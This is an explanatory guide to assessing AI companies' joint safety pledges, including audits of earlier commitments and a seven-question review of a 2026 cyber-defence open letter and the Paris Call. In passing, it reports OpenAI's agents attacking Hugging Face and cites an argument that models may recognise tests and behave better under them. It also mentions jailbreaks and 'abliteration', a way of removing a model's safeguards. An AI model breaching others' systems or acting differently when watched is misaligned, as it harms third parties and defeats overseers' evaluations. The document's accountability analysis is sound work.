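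All 16 companies passed the easiest question because they had joined a consortium set up by a US government institute. Most of the seven that passed the question on risks did so by belonging to the Frontier Model Forum, which hadn't yet begun formal information sharing. Its members signed their information-sharing agreement only in March 2025, after the study's cut-off date.

A pledge about elections left even less evidence. In February 2024, 27 companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and TikTok, promised eight kinds of action against deceptive AI content. *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), by the Brennan Center, a policy institute that studies democracy, examined what the companies reported to a US senator, on the pledge's website and to the Center itself. Most answered the senator, but fewer than half reported in either of the other two ways. On average, companies'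 reports addressed 66.4% of their promises. That figure includes any promise a company wrote about, whether or not it was kept, because the Center didn't check the companies' claims.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to publish frameworks that set out which risks they would consider intolerable and what they would do about them. This is one of the few AI promises that anyone can check quickly. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the 20 signatories had not kept it by late 2025.

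The published frameworks were often thin. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of them on 65 criteria drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Low scores aren't surprising, since the older industries have had decades to develop their methods. But a company that matched its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, which suggests that much of the shortfall was a matter of choice.

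The latest broad assessment is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. A panel of outside experts graded nine companies in six areas. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the reviewers said Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development.

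A company can avoid breaking a promise by deleting it, and an assessor who reads only the current text may miss the change. Stelling and colleagues also found weakened commitments and noted that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible update from a retreat without a list of changes and the reasons for them. Anyone who audits a pledge should save a copy on the day it is signed.

### Why a good score may mean little

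Scores based on public documents reward companies for what they write. In *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), the Brennan Center rated Google's promise to educate the public as partly met based on the pledge's website, where Google wrote that it supported media literacy efforts. The Center rated the same promise as met based on Google's letter to the senator, which listed information panels and a €25 million investment. The ratings differ because Google gave more detail in the letter.

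This bias can lower or raise a company's score. A company with excellent security and a cautious legal department may score zero, while one with a good communications team may score well despite weak security. The scores are still useful for judging openness, which outsiders need anyway, but they are much less useful to a hospital that wants to know which model is safest.

Vague promises are easy to meet. The White House signatories promised to work on "protecting children", and Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for its partnerships with child-safety groups, even though encryption on Meta's platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. The promise to label AI-made images and sound had the highest average score, 92.2%, partly because companies that make neither passed automatically.

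Companies also have a legal reason to be vague. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own safety framework. A company is harder to fine if it writes that it "may consider" a pause than if it names the test result that would trigger one. A regulator could reduce this problem by requiring specific thresholds, so that precise companies aren't the only ones risking a fine.

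Finally, people who know how they will be judged tend to improve the score rather than what it is meant to measure. Economists call this Goodhart's law. Members can shorten their average time to fix by blocking the exact wording of a jailbreak within an hour and leaving its variations for later. They can increase their number of reports by splitting one finding into five. It helps to publish each measure beside another that would get worse if members gamed the first, such as the speed of fixes beside the share that survive a repeat test. An outside tester can also choose which variations to test after the members say they have finished.

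Models may also behave better in tests than in use. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that disclosure works well against trade secrets but poorly when a model can recognise a test and change its behaviour. Rost compares only six arrangements, was the only rater, and offers the comparison as a source of hypotheses. The concern is still a good reason not to rely on a published set of questions, because they may have been in a model's training data. New questions that resemble ordinary requests make a better test.

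### What to withhold, and who should see it

Some methods should stay secret. These include the text of jailbreaks that still work, details of how a company guards its weights, and test questions, which developers could train on.

A group can still give an outside checker the complete record and publish a version that is safe for everyone else.

| Subject | What the public sees | What the checker sees |
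|---|---|---|
| Test questions | Their subject, their number and a hash of the full set | The questions |
| Results | Failure rates, the number of attempts and the margin of error | Every answer, including those from abandoned runs |
| Open weaknesses | How many there are, and how long each has been open | The technical details, and which companies they affect |
| Security of weights | Which types of protection each company uses, and whether they passed inspection | Designs, access records and reports of past intrusions |

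The group should publish a hash of the test questions before the test begins. The hash would reveal any later change, as in Glasswing's ledger, so the group couldn't swap hard questions for easy ones after seeing the results.

The public still has to trust the checker, but it has more reason to do so if the checker chooses its own samples and publishes a list of what it asked for and didn't get. The Brennan Center suggests that companies signing a pledge pay into a common fund for audits, with independent experts supervising the auditors. This would have cost each of the 27 companies that signed the election pledge very little.

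Much of the secrecy can also be temporary. Once every member has fixed a jailbreak and the group has stopped using a test, the group can publish both. Other researchers can then repeat the test and find out whether the checker's result was correct.

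## Judging a new announcement step by step

An outsider can judge most joint announcements in about an hour by working through seven questions in order. About half that time is best spent reading the announcement itself, because press reports and leaders' posts often make promises sound firmer than they are. The rest can be spent on the list of signers, the websites of anyone named to check the promises, and published criticism.

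Two announcements from 2026 show how to apply the questions. OpenAI published the open letter *A call for collective action on cyber defense* on 27 August. Governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November at a meeting hosted by the French president, Emmanuel Macron.

It helps to save a copy of the text before starting, because published versions can differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) calls for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Élysée's version, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), adds one word to that list, "verification", which is what an outsider most needs.

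### 1. Is the problem specific?

The announcement's opening paragraphs should show who could get hurt and how. They should describe the problem specifically enough that someone could tell in a year whether it had got worse.

The August letter does fairly well. Its signers expect AI-enabled attacks to become far more common within months and name hospitals, water treatment plants and internet infrastructure as targets. They also list the weaknesses attackers use, such as unpatched software and weak authentication.

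An outsider should also compare the text with recent news. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI, Anthropic, others urge cyber defense action as AI models improve* (2026) pointed out that the letter followed several breaches by advanced models, including the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The letter doesn't mention these breaches. The closest it comes is asking AI companies to make their agents traceable and accountable.

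The Paris Call is broader. It covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control over AI, and "abliteration", a way of removing a model's safeguards. However, Stanciuc (2026) noted in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that there are no shared risk limits. Two developers could therefore both say they were managing the risk of bioweapons while accepting very different amounts of it.

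### 2. Who is in, and who important is missing?

To answer this question, an outsider needs both the list of signers and a list of everyone who could cause or prevent the problem. The members of the Frontier Model Forum are a convenient start to the second list, and the outsider can then add the main Chinese and open-weight developers and the governments that oversee them.

Engadget's *OpenAI, Google and dozens of other companies publish open letter* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business among the more than 100 companies that signed the August letter. Hugging Face also signed, a month after OpenAI's agents attacked it. OpenAI approves each new signer but states no condition for approval, so a customer can't judge a signer's own security from its signature. Most of the other signers are technology and financial companies, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic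 Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026). Governments, hospitals and water utilities would have to do much of the work the signers recommend.

The first list of the Paris Call's backers had six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Sakana AI, Synthesia, Domyn and Black Forest Labs). Four civil society groups also backed the call. By the next morning, the list in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) included Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but no longer included Sakana AI. It is unclear whether Sakana AI withdrew or the Dutch government left it out by mistake.

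The missing signatories matter more than these changes. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and Amazon is on neither list, so the Call has only three of the Frontier Model Forum's six members. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the talks. Macron wrote afterwards that he had obtained commitments "from everyone", which an outsider could easily take to include the Americans.

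A missing signature can have several explanations. In December, Google joined Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia in signing the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for responsible AI development drafted by a British foundation (LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*). Google therefore doesn't oppose all pledges, and a journalist could ask what it disliked about the one in Paris.

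### 3. What does each member have to do, and by when?

The quickest way to tell whether a company has promised anything is to underline the verbs in its announcement. A company that "commits to" something has made a promise, but one that "recognizes", "acknowledges" or "explores" something has not. The next step is to look for dates.

The August letter consists almost entirely of instructions, such as "Fix the highest-risk weaknesses", addressed to four groups: all organisations, security companies and their technology partners, governments, and frontier AI companies. The signers want the AI companies to provide "significant funding" and access to their models, but no signer promises a sum or a date. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported that the signers believe organisations have only months to prepare, which makes the lack of a sum or date odd.

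The Paris Call contains some real promises. Developers commit to disclosing their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to having ways to shut down any model operations within their control, including during training. The words "within their control" exclude copies of an open-weight model that others have downloaded.

The promise on outside testing is much weaker. Developers will support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company could change nothing and still say it had complied. Macron's summary, in Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*, mentions independent public assessments without these qualifications.

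The promise to share alerts is also weaker than it first looks. A sentence in bold commits the signers to "information sharing, reporting and early warning systems", but in the details below it they only recognise the value of better reporting and of exploring whether a new mechanism would help. No signer has promised to send a particular kind of alert to anyone by a set deadline.

The signers also commit to comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight and with independent evaluation. This would require very little in a country with no such standards, but could become more demanding if the country adopted strict ones. The Call sets no deadline for any of its promises.

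### 4. What does it cost them?

Outsiders can judge a member's contribution by what it gives up beyond what it was already doing, such as money, staff, secrecy or an earlier launch date. The company's earlier announcements show what it had already planned.

Signing the August letter required almost nothing of the companies, and its advice could bring many of them business. The letter recommends that organisations replace old systems and use frontier models for the hardest security problems, and that governments speed up the expansion of "trusted access programs". OpenAI runs one called Trusted Access for Cyber. Sophos, a security company that signed, explained that it believes in openness and regards cyber defence as a shared responsibility. It also sells the kind of protection the letter recommends. None of this makes the advice wrong, since a hospital should patch its software no matter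 who profits.

How much the Paris Call would burden its signers depends on decisions that nobody has made yet. Testing a shutdown mechanism on a large training run could be expensive, but it would add little expense for a developer that already stops and restarts its runs. The signers also agree to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations, which could embarrass them unless each company decides for itself which findings are sensitive.

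### 5. Who can check, and may they publish?

An outsider should look for a named assessor, then for that assessor's own account of its access and its right to publish. Companies tend to describe these arrangements more favorably than their assessors do.

The August letter does not name anyone. Outsiders can check whether a few of its requests have been met, for instance by asking a developer how much it has given to water utilities.

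The Paris Call gives roles to national authorities and independent evaluators, but doesn't name an evaluator or guarantee one the right to publish. Its public repository and its commitment by governments to offer secure channels for whistleblowers may be more useful. The repository could hold test methods, risk assessments and stress test results. An employee who knows that a shutdown mechanism doesn't work could use the secure channels to report it without the company's agreement.

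### 6. Are the method and the measures stated?

A good announcement includes at least one figure that could later embarrass its signers, and explains how to calculate it. These details usually appear near the end or in an annex, if they appear at all.

Here the August letter is better than the Paris Call. It suggests measuring progress by how many organisations are protected, how quickly defenders contain attacks and whether fixes work. The last two measures are fairly close to the outcome that matters, which is less harm. But the suggestion appears only in the advice to security companies and their partners, so it doesn't apply to the AI developers. The letter also sets no baseline and assigns nobody to collect the figures.

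The Paris signers promise common technical standards and a standard format for results, but leave the measures for later. That is reasonable in November 2026, because nine governments and nine companies could hardly have agreed on test methods in a day, but it would be much less reasonable a year later.

### 7. What happens to a member that fails?

Neither text contains words such as "suspend", "expel" or "fine", which would indicate a penalty for breaking a promise. The August letter doesn't need them, because its signers made no promise they could break. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the Paris Call lacks enforcement. Governments that signed it could still punish a company under their own laws. They also "recognize" that laws should clarify who is accountable for large-scale damage, but this is weaker than committing to clarify it.

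If an agreement has no penalties, the best substitute is the signers' record of keeping similar promises. In February 2025, MLex reported that companies' responses to earlier international commitments, including those from the Seoul summit, were patchy. Some experts thought legislation might be necessary. By late 2025, 60% of the Seoul signatories had published a safety framework as promised. Because that promise was easy to check, 60% is probably a generous starting estimate for how many companies will do what the Paris Call's headlines suggest.

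### The answers side by side

| Question | Open letter, 27 August 2026 | Paris Call, 9 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Is the problem specific? | Mostly. It names targets and weaknesses, but not the signers' own breaches. | Partly. It names types of risk, but sets no limits. |
| Who is in, and who is missing? | Over 100 companies, mostly in technology and finance. Governments and utilities would have to do much of the work. | Six countries and ten companies at first, then nine of each on the Dutch list. The US, China, Google, Meta and Amazon are missing. |
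| What must members do, and by when? | Nothing binding, and no dates | Disclose risks, be able to shut models down, and support outside testing "where appropriate". No dates. |
| What does it cost them? | Almost nothing, and it may bring some of them business | Unclear until someone decides what to test and publish |
| Who can check, and may they publish? | Nobody named | National authorities and evaluators, with no stated right to publish |
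| Are method and measures stated? | Three sensible measures, with no baseline and nobody to collect them | Promised for later |
| What happens to a member that fails? | Nothing | Nothing under the Call itself |
| Main criticism | It states the obvious (Engadget's subheading was "Duh."), and Public Citizen called it hypocritical. | CeSIA says it lacks teeth. |
| Defenders' reply | Sophos says cyber defence needs coordinated action by companies and governments. | Macron says the talks produced commitments on testing, alerts and responsibility. |
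| Follow-up by early December | No joint progress report appears to exist. | Three more governments signed. The repository does not appear to exist yet. |

By early December 2026, the letter was best read as a believable warning with sensible advice, and very weak evidence about the companies that signed it. The Paris Call was stronger because some of its promises could become checkable, but there was no evidence yet that it had changed what any developer did.

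### Why a total score would mislead

Giving each answer 0, 1 or 2 points and adding them up can hide a serious weakness. Suppose one group scores 2 on five questions but 0 on checking and 0 on penalties. Another scores 2 on the problem, checking and penalties, and 1 on everything else. Both get 10 out of 14, but outsiders can catch the second group's members when they fail, while they can't confirm that the first group does anything it promises.

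People also use the answers to make different decisions. A hospital choosing a model should care most about what each developer must do and who checks that it does. A legislator deciding whether to drop a bill needs to know what happens to a company that breaks its commitments. The August letter may be useful to an engineer who only wants to know which weaknesses to repair first, even though it would score close to zero on four of the seven questions.

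A statement with a low score can also be a good first step. A hospital's security chief who has asked for money for years can now show the board that more than 100 companies consider the matter urgent. A regulator in Finland or Canada can quote the Paris Call when asking a developer to demonstrate its shutdown mechanism. But these benefits depend on somebody using the statement, and the signers deserve credit only if they help.

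### Two ways to get it wrong

One mistake is to dismiss early work because it has no results yet. The Frontier Model Forum began in July 2023, and its members signed their information-sharing agreement 20 months later. A critic who looked for shared warnings after the first year would have found no formal exchange and might have concluded there would never be one.

The opposite mistake is to treat activity as achievement. The audit of the White House commitments did this when it gave companies credit for the Forum's information sharing before the formal exchange had begun.

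There were many chances to make this second mistake in the weeks after the Paris Call. The UK and Norway agreed to work more closely on AI security and international governance, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The British government also wanted to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, as Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026) reported. The Dumfries House Principles followed in December. These further statements and plans may produce results, but none of them shows that an evaluator tested a model or that a company sent an alert because of the Call.

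An outsider can avoid both mistakes by asking what a serious group would have by now. After a month, it should have a settled list of members and someone in charge of the next step. After six months, it should have a timetable and a first piece of finished work. It is fair to ask for evidence of reduced harm only after a year or more, and even then the evidence may be limited.

Wrongly crediting an initiative can also be harder to undo than wrongly dismissing one. A customer who wrongly dismisses a new initiative can change their mind next year, but a legislator who wrongly credits one and drops a bill may not get another chance for several years. Legislators should therefore demand more evidence before relying on a pledge.

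### What to look for in 2027

It helps to write down in advance what would change the verdict, because someone hoping for progress can see it in almost any later event. The dates below are six and twelve months after each announcement.

| Date | Signs that should raise an outsider's opinion | Signs that should lower it |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February 2027, August letter | AI developers publish how much money and model access they have given to hospitals and utilities since August. | The only news is more signatures or another letter. |
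| 9 May 2027, Paris Call | The repository is online, with comparable results from several developers. Someone is in charge of alerts. | There is no repository and no timetable for one. |
| 27 August 2027, August letter | Someone other than the signers reports how quickly hospitals and utilities contain attacks, compared with a year earlier. | Signers report only how many tools they have handed out. |
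| 9 November 2027, Paris Call | Independent evaluators have published results for every frontier developer that signed, including unwelcome ones. | A developer has refused a test as not "appropriate", or kept quiet about a serious incident that other signers needed to know about. |

Developers may have good reasons not to name the organisations they support. A hospital, for example, may not want attackers to know that it needed help. Developers could still publish totals. A developer might have spent the same money without the letter. Anthropic, for example, had already promised usage credits for Project Glasswing in April. Only spending beyond earlier plans should count in the letter's favour.

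New signatures on the Paris Call would be good news if they came from the United States, China, Google or Meta and the promises stayed as strong as before. If getting them to join required adding another "where appropriate" to the text, the Call would have more members, but each would be promising less.
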